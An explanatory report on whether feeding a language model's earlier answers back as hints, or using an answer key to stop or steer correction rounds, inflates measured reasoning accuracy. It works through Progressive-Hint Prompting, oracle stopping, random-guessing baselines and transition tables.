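# Does feeding a model's answers back as hints inflate its measured reasoning accuracy?

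## How a model's answers are fed back as hints

In hint feedback, a language model is asked the same question again with its earlier answers included in the prompt as hints. Final answers from such procedures often score higher on a benchmark than first answers do. The difference could reflect better reasoning or the presence of a correct answer in the prompt, and the two are easy to confuse. *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a shopkeeper takes 20% off everything for one day and must then work out what percentage increase will restore the original prices. The model first answered 20%. The second prompt repeated the question with a hint that the answer was near 20%, and the model set the discounted price at 0.8x and correctly answered 25%. The third prompt listed both answers as hints, the model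 answered 25% again, and the run ended. Scoring the last answer instead of the first therefore changes the result from wrong to right. The third prompt contained the correct answer only because the model had produced it one call earlier.

A round is one call to the model within such a procedure. Round 1 includes no hint, and its answer is called the base answer. The evaluator scores answers against the answer key, which is the benchmark's list of correct answers. Single-pass accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right in one call without a hint, and procedure accuracy is the share it gets right by the end of the procedure. On the shopkeeper problem alone, single-pass accuracy is 0% and procedure accuracy is 100%.

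### Progressive-Hint Prompting

The shopkeeper run follows a method that Zheng and colleagues call Progressive-Hint Prompting. It starts from an ordinary prompt, usually a chain-of-thought prompt. As Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) defined it in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, this kind of prompt places a few solved problems, with their intermediate steps written out, before the question. The model then writes out its own steps before answering. Zheng and colleagues also tried a plainer prompt whose solved problems give only the answers, and one with longer and harder solved problems. In round 1, the model receives whichever of these prompts the experimenter has chosen, unchanged, and gives the base answer.

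From round 2 onwards, the question includes a hint in brackets, "Hint: The answer is near to", followed by every answer so far. The reply starts by repeating the list. Its first sentence begins "We know the Answer Hints", and its second begins "With the Answer Hints" and ends "we will answer the question". The reasoning comes after that. The model opens this way because it imitates the solved problems in the new prompt, which all have the same opening. This imitation could be quite mechanical. When the hint was blank, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of that period, made up a hint of 16, repeated it, and finished with the answer 0. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a slightly later model, asked for the missing hint and did not answer.

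Whoever writes the solved problems cannot know whether the hints in a real run will be right, so Zheng and colleagues included both cases:

- A grove has 15 trees, and after some planting it has 21. How many trees did the workers plant? The hint is 6, which is correct. The solution rehearses the 6, subtracts 15 from 21 and ends with 6.
- A car park holds 3 cars and 2 more arrive. How many are there now? The hints are 10 and 8, both wrong. The solution rehearses 10 and 8, makes no use of them, adds 3 and 2, and ends with 5.

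The tree problem is meant to help the model keep a correct answer, and the car problem to let it change a wrong one. Of the eight solved problems in the arithmetic prompt, four include the right answer among their hints and four do not. Some include both right and wrong hints, such as a problem about lollipops whose answer is 8 and whose hints are 8 and 12. These correct hints apply only to the solved problems, so they demonstrate the format without revealing the answer to the benchmark question that follows.

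The rounds continue until two consecutive answers match, so each question takes at least two rounds. One question asked how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model answered 540 metres twice, and the run stopped. A relay-race problem took five rounds. One team needs 220 seconds and the other 222, and the question is by how many seconds the faster team wins. The model answered −2, 145, −2, 2 and 2. The run continued after the second −2 because the answer just before it was 145, and the prompt for round 5 included all four earlier answers as hints.

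Repetition stopping ends the rounds when an answer repeats, without consulting the answer key, so a run can end on a wrong answer. In one problem, the model had to work out how many oranges in a basket of 25 are good if 1 is bad, 20% are unripe and 2 are sour. The correct answer is 17, but the model answered 2, then 17.2, then 17.2 again, which ended the run.

Researchers still build on this design, although the models of 2023 are out of date. In *History-Guided Iterative Visual Reasoning with Self-Correction*, Yang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ask a model questions about images. They add all of its earlier answers to the prompt and stop as soon as a new answer matches any of them. Under that rule, the relay run would have ended in round 3 with the answer −2.

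The hinted prompt in round 2 has its own versions of the solved problems, so the two rounds differ in both the solved problems and the hint. Comparing base answers with final answers therefore tests both changes at once. Zheng and colleagues also tried a merged prompt, which isolates the hint better because it includes both sets of solved problems in every round.

### Multi-round Thinking

Reasoning models, which write a long train of intermediate thought before they answer, can do without solved problems in the prompt. For these models Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, reduced hint feedback to a single added line, in a method they call Multi-round Thinking. In round 1 the model receives the question and returns a reasoning trace and an answer. The experimenter throws the trace away. The next prompt consists of the original question, the words "The assistant's previous answer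 is", the answer itself between a pair of tags, and the request "please re-answer". Writing P for the question and Aₙ for the answer of round n, the prompt for round n is

Pₙ = P + Aₙ₋₁

where the plus sign means joining the texts, with the fixed wording in between. Round 3 thus receives the answer of round 2 and nothing from round 1, whereas a Progressive-Hint prompt would list both. The reason for discarding the trace is that a model with its old reasoning in front of it may simply follow it again. With only the answer to go on, it has to derive a result afresh. There is no repetition stopping either: Tian and colleagues ran two rounds for most models and four for one of them, and scored every round.

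Other procedures pass on more than the answer. In the "turn scaling" of *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), each new solution starts from the whole previous solution. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) also keeps the full first attempt in the prompt, and adds a warning that it might contain an error. How to interpret a changed answer depends on the prompt's wording. "The answer is near to" suggests that the hint is roughly right, while a warning about errors suggests that it may be wrong. "Please re-answer" is more neutral, though a request to try again may also suggest that the first try was wrong.

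### Greedy decoding, sampling and voting

How a model chooses its words determines whether its answer could change without a hint. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding, which corresponds to a temperature of 0, always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same answer each time. Zheng and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main experiments, so a changed answer must come from the changed prompt.

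Sampling instead draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and a higher temperature spreads the draws more widely. Tian and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6. With sampling, an answer can change between rounds by chance, and a score from one draw per question is noisy. They therefore averaged over 32 draws per question for AIME 2024, a short mathematics competition, and 4 for MATH-500, a larger set. Single-pass accuracy in such an experiment means the average over draws.

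Sampling also allows extra calls to the model without any hints. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced one such method, self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The model produces several independent solutions to a question, 40 in their main experiments, and the most frequent final answer is taken as the result. Suppose five samples for the shopkeeper problem gave 25%, 20%, 25%, 33% and 25%. The vote would return 25%, although no prompt contained that answer as a hint. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the solutions do not interact, and that the vote can succeed even when the model is right only 30% of the time, provided that its wrong answers are scattered over many values.

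This makes self-consistency the obvious alternative to hint feedback. Both require extra model calls and neither needs the answer key, but only hint feedback lets one answer influence the next. Zheng and colleagues also combined the two methods, drawing 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions in each round.

### The transition table

Between round 1 and the final round, an answer can stay right, stay wrong, turn from wrong to right, or turn from right to wrong, and the literature has an example of each. The answer to the sprint problem stayed right, the answer to the orange problem changed but stayed wrong, and the answer to the shopkeeper problem turned from wrong to right. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a turn from right to wrong on a geometry problem with the answer 28°. In its method, the model criticises and rewrites its whole solution several times. One of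 the eight solutions had the right angle after the second and third passes but 112° after the fourth.

A transition table counts the questions of each kind. Here is one for 100 invented questions:

| | Right in final round | Wrong in final round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in round 1 | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong in round 1 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

Single-pass accuracy is (54 + 6)/100, or 60%. Procedure accuracy is (54 + 10)/100, or 64%. The 54 questions that stayed right appear in both sums and cancel, which leaves 10 − 6 = 4 percentage points. In general:

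change in accuracy = wrong-to-right share − right-to-wrong share

Both shares are fractions of all the questions. Bilal and colleagues state the identity, calling the shares recovery and regression, and Kumar and colleagues report the same two fractions beside the accuracies of the first and second attempts. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds whatever made the answers change, including a leaked answer. It is useful because two procedures with the same net gain can be very different to rely on. A gain of 4 points could come from 4 repairs per 100 questions and no damage, or from 30 repairs and 26 correct answers spoiled.

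*S²R* (2025), a paper on training models to check their own work, divides the number of repaired questions by the number that were wrong at first, and the number of spoiled questions by the number that were right at first. In the invented table, those rates are 10/40 = 25% and 6/60 = 10%. Because the denominators differ, each rate has to be weighted by the share of questions it applies to before subtracting. The gain in accuracy is then 0.40 × 25% − 0.60 × 10% = 4 points, as before, rather than the 15 points found by subtracting the rates directly.

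Written that way, the identity also shows that the change in accuracy depends on the starting accuracy. At the same two rates, a model that gets 80 of the 100 questions right in round 1 repairs 5 of its 20 wrong answers and spoils 8 of its 80 right ones, so its accuracy falls to 77%. If b is the repair rate and a is the spoiling rate, gains and losses balance at an accuracy of b/(a + b), here 25/35 or about 71%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *MarkovScale* that accuracy converges to this value over many rounds if the two rates stay fixed. They assume that each round depends only on the answer before it, which fits Multi-round Thinking better than a prompt with a growing list of hints.

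Sampling puts some questions in the off-diagonal cells of the table even without a hint. Suppose the model answers a given question correctly with probability p on each unhinted call. Across two independent calls, its answer goes from wrong to right with probability p(1 − p), and from right to wrong with the same probability. These flips cancel on average, so asking again and keeping the second answer changes which questions the model gets right but doesn't raise its expected score. A gain that remains after averaging over many draws must come from the hint, other changes to the prompt, or a rule that decides which answer counts as final.

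## What counts as answer leakage

Searching the third prompt of the shopkeeper run for the correct answer would flag the 25%, even though nobody copied it from the answer key. A definition of leakage must therefore depend on where the information came from.

Long before hint feedback, *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defined leakage as introducing information about the target, the thing a model has to predict, that "should not be legitimately available". Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, give the example of a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. A doctor would not have that information for a new patient, so the model's measured accuracy would be too high. Their survey found leakage in all 17 scientific fields it covered.

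Answer leakage occurs when information from a benchmark's answer key reaches the prompt, the stopping decision or the choice of final answer. The information can be much less than the answer itself. For example, including the word "wrong" in a prompt is leakage if the answer key is the reason it was included.

Using an answer key counts as leakage only if the key covers the questions being scored. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write hints for larger models that answer questions about images. They used the correct answers to 17,056 training questions to find hints that corrected mistakes. At test time, the small model received only the image, the question and the name of the larger model, and the 1,145 test questions had not been used in development. The hints raised the accuracy of three commercial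 models by 3.8 to 7.7 percentage points without leakage as defined here.

### Carry-over, contamination and informed hints

Answer carry-over means that a later round repeats a hinted answer that the model itself produced, without using the answer key. If a misprint in the key listed 30% for the shopkeeper problem, the prompts would stay the same and the model would still finish on 25%, but that answer would be marked wrong. If there were leakage, with the experimenter pasting the key into the prompt, the hint would change to 30%.

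*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) tested answer leakage in agents, which are models that take several steps and can look things up. The agents received either a document containing the correct answer or the same document with a wrong answer of similar type and length substituted. In the simplest version, three models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct document than with the altered one, so their success depended on the supplied answer.

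Material carried over from a model's earlier replies can do harm without being leakage. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models reuse faulty code, misapplied formulas and false claims from their own earlier replies. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) found that a model accepted corrections less often when it could see its earlier reasoning.

Test questions can also appear in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), they get there through copied benchmark files and through blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the problems. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a copy of a model trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six benchmarks scored 10.8 points higher on average than a copy trained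 on 15,000 clean examples. Contamination happens before round 1, so it can raise the accuracy of both the base answer and the final answer. A second prompt might also bring out a memorised answer that the first did not, but the model would have learned that answer in training rather than from the hint feedback.

Web search makes this distinction harder to maintain because a model can find the answer key during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "explicit answer leakage" for when an agent retrieves a page containing both the test question and its correct answer. This also counts as answer leakage here, although nobody intended it. For one agent, it affected nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions.

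Hints written by someone who knows the answer are a separate case. In tutoring research such as *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025), a hint writer receives the question with its answer and has to guide a student without revealing it. That field uses "answer leakage" to mean that a hint gives too much away. For a benchmark score, even a hint that doesn't reveal the answer is leakage if its writer used the key. Suppose the hint for the shopkeeper problem is that the increase applies to a smaller price. It doesn't mention 25%, but the writer may have chosen it because the key showed that 20% was wrong.

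Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, deliberately used such hints. They showed small models the correct answers to questions the models had got wrong, asked them to write hints for themselves, and rejected hints that contained the answer, though they acknowledge that subtler leakage may remain. They also used the answer key to choose which questions the models retried. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, which they took as evidence of limited self-correction, since a model that fails with this much help is unlikely to succeed without it. A large gain would have been much harder to interpret because leaked answers could have caused it.

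### The argument that hint feedback without the key cannot leak

The argument has three premises:

1. No step of the procedure reads the answer key. The prompts, the stopping rule and the choice of final answer depend only on the question and the model's outputs.
2. Nobody tuned the prompts, the number of rounds or any thresholds on the test questions.
3. The evaluator claims the score for the whole procedure, not for a single pass.

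If the first two premises hold, changing the key would not change any output. Let A be the final answer, q the question and K the entry for that question in the key. Then, for every possible answer a and every possible entry k:

P(A = a | q, do(K = k)) = P(A = a | q)

The "do" is notation from the study of cause and effect, and here it means that someone overwrites the entry with k. Overwriting lets the key vary, so the claim could be false. The shopkeeper problem has only one correct answer, so a correct key cannot vary once the question is fixed. The more familiar statement, that A and K are independent given q, would therefore be trivially true.

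The equation rules out a direct influence of the key on the model's answer, but the two can still be related. A good model agrees with the key on most questions because the question determines the correct answer and also leads the model to it.

A user of the procedure has no answer key. Since the procedure's outputs don't depend on one, the user is as likely to get any given answer as the evaluator was. The procedure's accuracy on the benchmark therefore estimates the share of similar questions that the user would get right. By the third premise, this is also what the evaluator claims.

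The word "similar" matters here because a contaminated model can satisfy the equation and would still do worse on new questions. Overwriting the key on the day of the test doesn't change what the model has already memorised. The argument rules out answer leakage, but a score can be misleading for other reasons.

### Objections to the premises

Hints from a stronger model or prompt are not leakage if they were produced without the answer key, even when they are usually right. Zheng and colleagues provide an extreme example on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With text-davinci-003, a plain prompt that showed answers without reasoning scored 16.0% when its own answers were fed back as hints. The same hinted prompt scored 60.3% when the hints came from a prompt with long worked solutions. Neither prompt used the key, so a user could obtain the same 44.3-point gain. The user would have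 no reason to, though, because the stronger prompt scored 67.0% by itself, and passing its answers to the plain prompt lowered accuracy.

The same reply applies to hints from a stronger model. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models the complete reasoning of stronger ones. On AIME problems, the weaker models came within 0.17 points of the stronger models' accuracy on average. When the weaker models had to answer at once from part of the reasoning, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only when that part already stated the correct answer. Cheng and colleagues call this answer leakage, but they use the term more loosely than this report does. The stronger model supplied the correct answer, and the researchers used the key to find where it appeared. The first premise still holds, and the accuracy is mostly due to the stronger model.

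Tuning is a more serious problem, because researchers often choose prompts by looking at test results. Kapoor and Narayanan count a similar practice as leakage, in which researchers choose a model's inputs by how well they predict on the test set. Zheng and colleagues compared several wordings of their hinted prompt on the benchmarks they used for their main results. With the long worked solutions, accuracy on GSM8K was 68.3% without the two sentences that repeat the hints, 70.5% with only the first, 69.3% with only the second and 71.6% with both. This doesn't prove that they chose the wording from these scores, and with shorter worked solutions, the version they adopted wasn't the best on average.

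Picking the best of four wordings by test score passes at most two bits of information from the answer key to the procedure, whereas a right-or-wrong verdict on every question could pass more than a thousand. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If four equally good wordings had independent errors of that size, the best score would overstate the true accuracy by about 1.3 points on average. The overstatement is probably smaller in practice, because all four wordings are tested on the same questions and their errors tend to go in the same direction. But many of the gains reported for hint feedback are only a point or two, so the objection cannot be dismissed.

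The remedy is to tune on questions outside the test set. *LEDGE* (2026), a study of models that correct generated images, chose its final model on a development set and ran the official benchmark once. This satisfies the second premise for one team, but it doesn't remove the effect of choices made across a whole field. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that when many researchers try to improve on the same benchmark, the methods the field keeps come to fit it, much as if everyone had tuned on one shared test set.

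The third premise fails whenever readers mistake the score for single-pass ability. A figure of 95.5% for GPT-4 with hints will often appear in a table beside scores from single calls, although the procedure used about two calls per question. The reply is that a misreading doesn't change what the procedure can do, but the evaluator must still report single-pass accuracy and compare the procedure with other uses of the same number of calls. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate two claims that researchers often confuse. Showing that a model can improve its own answers requires starting from the best first answers it can give, while showing that a procedure is better than the alternatives requires testing it against strong ones that use a similar amount of compute.

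### Five hard cases

The table applies the definition to five cases that are easy to misjudge.

| What the procedure uses | Does it use the key to the scored question? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | No | Carry-over if the model repeats it; no leakage |
| A stronger model's answer | No, unless that model had access to the key | No leakage, but the stronger model deserves credit |
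| A list of answers known to be wrong | Yes, if the key showed that they were wrong | Leakage, unless a user could have ruled them out too |
| Stopping only when the answer is right | Yes, after each answer | Leakage |
| A worked example whose hint equals its own solution | No, unless the example is also a test question | No leakage |

Knowing which answers are wrong can help someone find the right one. Someone who knows nothing about the subject and guesses at random on a question with four options is right 25% of the time. If they can check each guess against the answer key and rule out the wrong ones, their chance of having found the answer rises to 50% after two guesses, 75% after three and 100% after four. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) includes experiments in which the model learns from the answer key that its answer is wrong, but not where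 the error is. The paper calls this "oracle verification". An oracle is a source of correct verdicts that a real user would not have.

Sometimes a user can find the errors without the answer key. In the shopkeeper problem, a price of 100 falls to 80 after the discount, and adding 20% brings it only to 96. Anyone can do this check, so a prompt that uses it to rule out 20% contains no leaked information. Progressive-Hint Prompting is different because it lists earlier answers as hints without marking them right or wrong. Under oracle stopping, however, the rounds end at the first correct answer, so every answer on that list would be wrong.

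Stopping only when the answer is right is leakage, even if no prompt contains information from the answer key. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, note that this rule prevents the model from changing a correct answer to an incorrect one. The right-to-wrong cell in a transition table is then always zero. They call the resulting scores "indicative of an oracle's performance". *Zugwise* (2026), a paper on software that reads handwritten chess scoresheets, describes a similar problem in a test where an oracle supplies the correct move whenever the software gets stuck. The test lets the researchers study every difficulty in a game, but the paper warns against reporting the result as the software's own performance.

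The tree problem in the Progressive-Hint prompt is an example of the last case in the table. Zheng and colleagues also tried prompts in which all the worked examples had wrong hints. With the long worked solutions, GSM8K accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 67.0% without hint feedback and 71.6% with a mix of correct-hint and wrong-hint examples. Most of the gain remained when no example had a correct hint. The tree problem would fall under a different case if it were a test question, because the prompt would then contain an answer from the answer key.

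### Two senses of "inflated"

A score can be inflated because it relies on the answer key, which users don't have. This happens with oracle stopping and with any hint that depends on the key. Such a score can still be useful as an upper limit if the evaluator labels it as one.

A score can also be real but credited to the wrong cause. Kamoi and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction when they call some evaluations of self-correction "unrealistic", because they use the correct answers, and others "unfair", because they start from needlessly weak first answers. Huang and colleagues found an unfair evaluation in a task that asks a model to write text containing a given set of words. With an earlier paper's prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 over seven calls, but the later prompts explained the task better than the first one did. When Huang and colleagues put the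 full instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. A user could have obtained the earlier score of 61.1, but it was not evidence that the model could correct itself.

If hint feedback satisfies the first two premises, a user could obtain the score it produces, so the score is not inflated in that sense. But hints can easily get credit for gains that came from something else. In their summary of the GPT-4 results, Zheng and colleagues report a rise on GSM8K from 92%, the best previously published result, to 95.5%. Their own GPT-4 run scored 94.9% without hints, so 2.9 of the 3.5 points did not come from hints.

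## When the answer key controls the rounds

On the relay-race problem, whose correct answer is 2, the model answered −2, 145, −2, 2 and 2 over five rounds. An evaluator with the answer key could have stopped the run at the fourth answer because it was right, told the model along the way that −2 and 145 were wrong, or let all five rounds run and counted the question as solved because at least one answer was 2. All three are answer leakage, and some experiments combine them.

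### Why oracle stopping can only raise the score

Under oracle stopping, the right-to-wrong cell of the transition table is always zero, so the change in accuracy equals the wrong-to-right share. A model's score therefore cannot fall, however bad the model is at correcting itself. Extra attempts also go only to questions the model still has wrong. Repetition stopping ended the orange problem on the wrong answer 17.2, but oracle stopping would have given it another round.

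The earlier invented example, with a base accuracy of 60%, a repair rate of 25% and a spoiling rate of 10%, shows how large the effect can be.

| Accuracy (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question asked again | 60 | 64 | 66.6 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| Oracle stopping | 60 | 70 | 77.5 | 83.1 | 100 |

The model is the same in both rows. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, give the formula behind the second row. If A₀ is the accuracy of the base answers and b is the repair rate, accuracy after t corrections is

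Aₜ = 1 − (1 − b)ᵗ(1 − A₀)

because each correction leaves a fraction 1 − b of the remaining errors. Any repair rate above zero leads to 100% in the end, and they report that models with an oracle did converge to 100%. The formula assumes that b stays constant. This is probably too optimistic for a small number of rounds on hard questions, since the easy errors go first and the model may keep repeating its answers to the rest.

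### Huang and colleagues' oracle experiment

Researchers had reported large gains from two earlier self-correction methods that used the answer key as a guide. Huang and colleagues repeated this set-up in 2023 with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The model first answered the question in one call. Each correction then took two more calls, one for the model to review its answer and one for it to answer again using the review. The evaluator stopped as soon as an answer matched the key, or after two corrections, so a question took at most five calls.

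Their benchmarks were GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (everyday reasoning with five options per question) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The last column below is calculated from their accuracies.

| Model | Benchmark | Questions | Base answers (%) | Oracle stopping (%) | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 1,319 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 1,221 | 75.8 | 89.7 | 57% |
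| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 100 | 26.0 | 29.0 | 4% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 200 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 44% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 200 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 19% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 100 | 49.0 | 59.0 | 20% |

All six scores rose with the answer key, but when Huang and colleagues removed it, all six fell after two corrections. Some of the gains were tiny. GPT-4's two-point gain on GSM8K amounts to four questions. The models are long out of date, so the sizes of the gains are only of historical interest, but the reason scores could not fall with the key applies to any model.

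### What random guessing would score

GPT-3.5's 13.9-point gain on CommonSenseQA is less impressive when compared with what random guessing could achieve using the same answer key. Huang and colleagues included this comparison in the first version of their paper. Their baseline keeps the model's base answers and replaces each wrong one with a random guess among the options that the key has not yet ruled out.

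The base answers are wrong on 24.2% of questions. A guess among the four remaining options corrects a quarter of these, which adds 6.05 points and brings accuracy to about 81.9%. The 18.15% still wrong have three options left each, so a second guess adds another 6.05 points and brings accuracy to 87.9%. A third guess brings it to about 94%, and a fourth brings it to 100% because only one option is left.

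The printed formula divides the remaining errors by 5 − k, so the result depends on whether the base answer is numbered 0 or 1. If it is number 0, the divisors are 5 and 4, and the results are 80.6% and 85.5%. But dividing by 5 would mean that the guesser might pick the option just marked wrong. The paper's figure of 87.9% requires divisors of 4 and then 3, so the base answer has to be number 1.

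The steps are equal for a simple reason. If the guesser tries the remaining options in random order, the correct one is equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth. With m options, a base accuracy of a and j guesses, the expected accuracy is

a + (1 − a) × j/(m − 1)

for j up to m − 1. The fewer the options, the faster the guesser reaches 100%:

| Options per question | Base answers (%) | 1 guess | 2 guesses | 3 guesses | 4 guesses |
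|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.8 | 100 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 75.8 | 83.9 | 91.9 | 100 | – |
| 5 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 87.9 | 94.0 | 100 |

On true-or-false questions, a single correction under oracle stopping is worth nothing as evidence, because simply switching every rejected answer gives a perfect score.

GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, compared with 87.9% for guessing. It corrected about 170 of its roughly 296 errors, while guessing would correct about 148, give or take 9. GPT-3.5 therefore probably did a little better than chance, but guessing alone would produce 12.1 points of its 13.9-point gain. GPT-4 did much worse than chance, at 85.5% compared with 91.0%. It corrected 7 of its 36 errors, while guessing would correct about 18, give or take 3, and that gap is too large to be bad luck. This is probably because the guesser never returns to a rejected option, whereas a model can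 repeat its answer and is most likely to do so when it is confidently wrong.

Eliminating wrong answers barely helps with open-ended numeric questions. If the answer to a GSM8K problem were equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, two guesses after a wrong answer would correct about 0.2% of the errors and raise accuracy from 75.9% to just under 76%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose much further, to 84.3%. Huang and colleagues point out in a footnote that a random number generator would also hit the right answer eventually, and that nobody would call this an improvement in reasoning.

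For open-ended questions, a fairer baseline is to ask the same model again without any hint or review, and stop when its answer matches the same key. If each independent call has probability p of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in t calls is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. For p = 0.3, this is 30% after one call, 51% after two and 66% after three, with no change in the model's ability. At a temperature of 1, which Huang and colleagues used for both models here, much of the GSM8K gain could have come from this kind of resampling. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* makes the same criticism of earlier work on self-correction, where gains "often reflect brute-force resampling".

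### Telling the model that it is wrong

An evaluator can also put the verdict from the key into the prompt. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) gives two versions of a correction prompt. Without the key, the prompt suggests that there "might be" an error in the solution. With the key, it states that there is an error and that any answer the model has already given is also wrong. The second version gives the model a list of options to avoid, like the one the random guesser has. One test on questions about images did something similar by showing the model only the earlier answers that the key marked as wrong.

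In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) measured how well models use feedback on whether their answers are right, using 709 items from MalAlgoQA. Each item gives a mathematics question with a selected answer, and the model has to choose which of four explanations leads to that answer. After the first attempt, a prompt stated whether the model's choice was right and asked it to reconsider or confirm. Because right choices also got another round, models could change them to wrong ones, and the right-to-wrong cell could be above zero.

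Guessing among the three remaining explanations would repair 33.3% of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%. Mistral-Large and Llama-3.1-405B repaired about 17%, half the chance rate. A hint that their answer was wrong was evidently not enough to make these two models change it. None of the five models is current, and the stronger ones did better, so newer models may well use the same hint better.

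Telling the models when their answers were correct also helped. They then kept 97% to 99.9% of those answers, and Tao and colleagues attribute much of the gain over unaided revision to this, especially for the weaker models. Mistral-Large scored 75.0% at first, 74.1% after revising without the answer key and 77.6% after revising with it. It would have scored 83.3% if it had kept its right answers and guessed at random whenever it was told an answer was wrong.

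Tao and colleagues label their experiment as a diagnosis with an oracle, and *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* labels its own the same way. Its method asks the model to find the first faulty step in a rejected solution, discards that step and everything after it, and continues from there. In one run, Qwen-32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines. It answered √16337/35, then 59√85/85, then 7, and the loop ended because 7 matched the key. Without the key, a user would have had three different answers and no sign that the last was right.

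The paper reports a 15–31% improvement from correction with the answer key. Three of its six benchmarks are multiple choice, where guessing by elimination would also do well, so that range alone is weak evidence of self-correction. The experiment's comparison with a second version of the method is more informative. That version started from the same solutions and used the same key, but treated each solution as continuous text instead of separate steps. Working in steps repaired 34% more wrong solutions, a difference the key cannot explain because both versions had it. The paper also tests the method without the key.

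### KOR-Bench's self-correction gain

*KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) tests models on puzzles, ciphers and other tasks with newly invented rules. It reports that self-correction improved the performance of 16 models by an average of 10.36%. The main text describes guiding models to identify their errors and reflect on them but does not mention an oracle, so it is harder to tell whether the answer key controlled the rounds.

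The appendix suggests that the answer key determined which problems went on to another round. In each of up to four corrections, the prompt begins "Your answer is incorrect" and asks for a correct one. The correction rate is the number of problems repaired in a round divided by the number "still unresolved" from the previous round. Someone had to consult the key to know which problems were unresolved, and the prompt only makes sense if the solved problems had been dropped. Ma and colleagues do not say outright that they did this. They could in principle have told the models that every answer was wrong, including the right ones, and used the key only to compute the rates. But the more natural reading is that they used the key to select the problems, in which case the 10.36% was obtained with oracle stopping and is not evidence that the models can correct themselves unaided.

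The pattern across tasks fits this reading. The highest correction rate, 44.05% in the first correction, was for questions about fictional worlds, the only category made up entirely of multiple-choice questions. Ruling out the rejected option may explain part of that. A model may also have answered from real-world knowledge at first, then switched to following the story once told it was wrong. A comparison with random guessing would help separate the two explanations.

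### Counting the best round afterwards

The evaluator can also let the rounds run without the answer key and use it only for scoring afterward. A "cumulative solved" curve counts a question as solved from the first round with a right answer, even if the model later gives a wrong one. A "best of all rounds" score counts a question as solved if any answer in the whole run was right, so neither measure can fall as rounds are added.

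Counting a question as solved if any answer within the round limit matches the key gives the same score as oracle stopping with the same limit, provided that the prompts don't reveal whether earlier answers were correct. The only practical difference is that oracle stopping skips the rounds after the first match. This cumulative score can rise with more rounds by chance alone. A model with a 40% chance of answering each question correctly in each of twelve independent rounds would have a flat accuracy of 40% and a cumulative score of 99.8%.

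Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, plot both per-round and cumulative accuracy. They had models rework their solutions to 50 hard mathematics problems for twelve rounds, under five different instructions such as "refine it" or a request to elaborate on each step. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, was right 6.9% of the time in round 1 and 40.5% in round 12. Its cumulative score by round 12 was 92%, or 46 of the 50 problems. The paper does not define this score, but a count out of 50 suggests that a problem counted as solved once any of the five instructions had led to a right answer, which would allow 60 attempts per problem. The rise to 40.5% is a real change in the model's answers, and the further 51.5 points come from using the answer key to pick out right answers.

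In one of the paper's examples, Claude Sonnet 4 had to find the size from which a certain kind of graph is always connected. The correct answer is 14. The model was wrong in the first two rounds, right in rounds 3 to 6, and then went back to 15 for the remaining six. On the cumulative curve, this problem counts as solved from round 3 onwards, but a user who took the final answer would have got 15. Javaji and colleagues correctly remark that an automatic check against the correct answer would have prevented the relapse, but such a check is oracle stopping.

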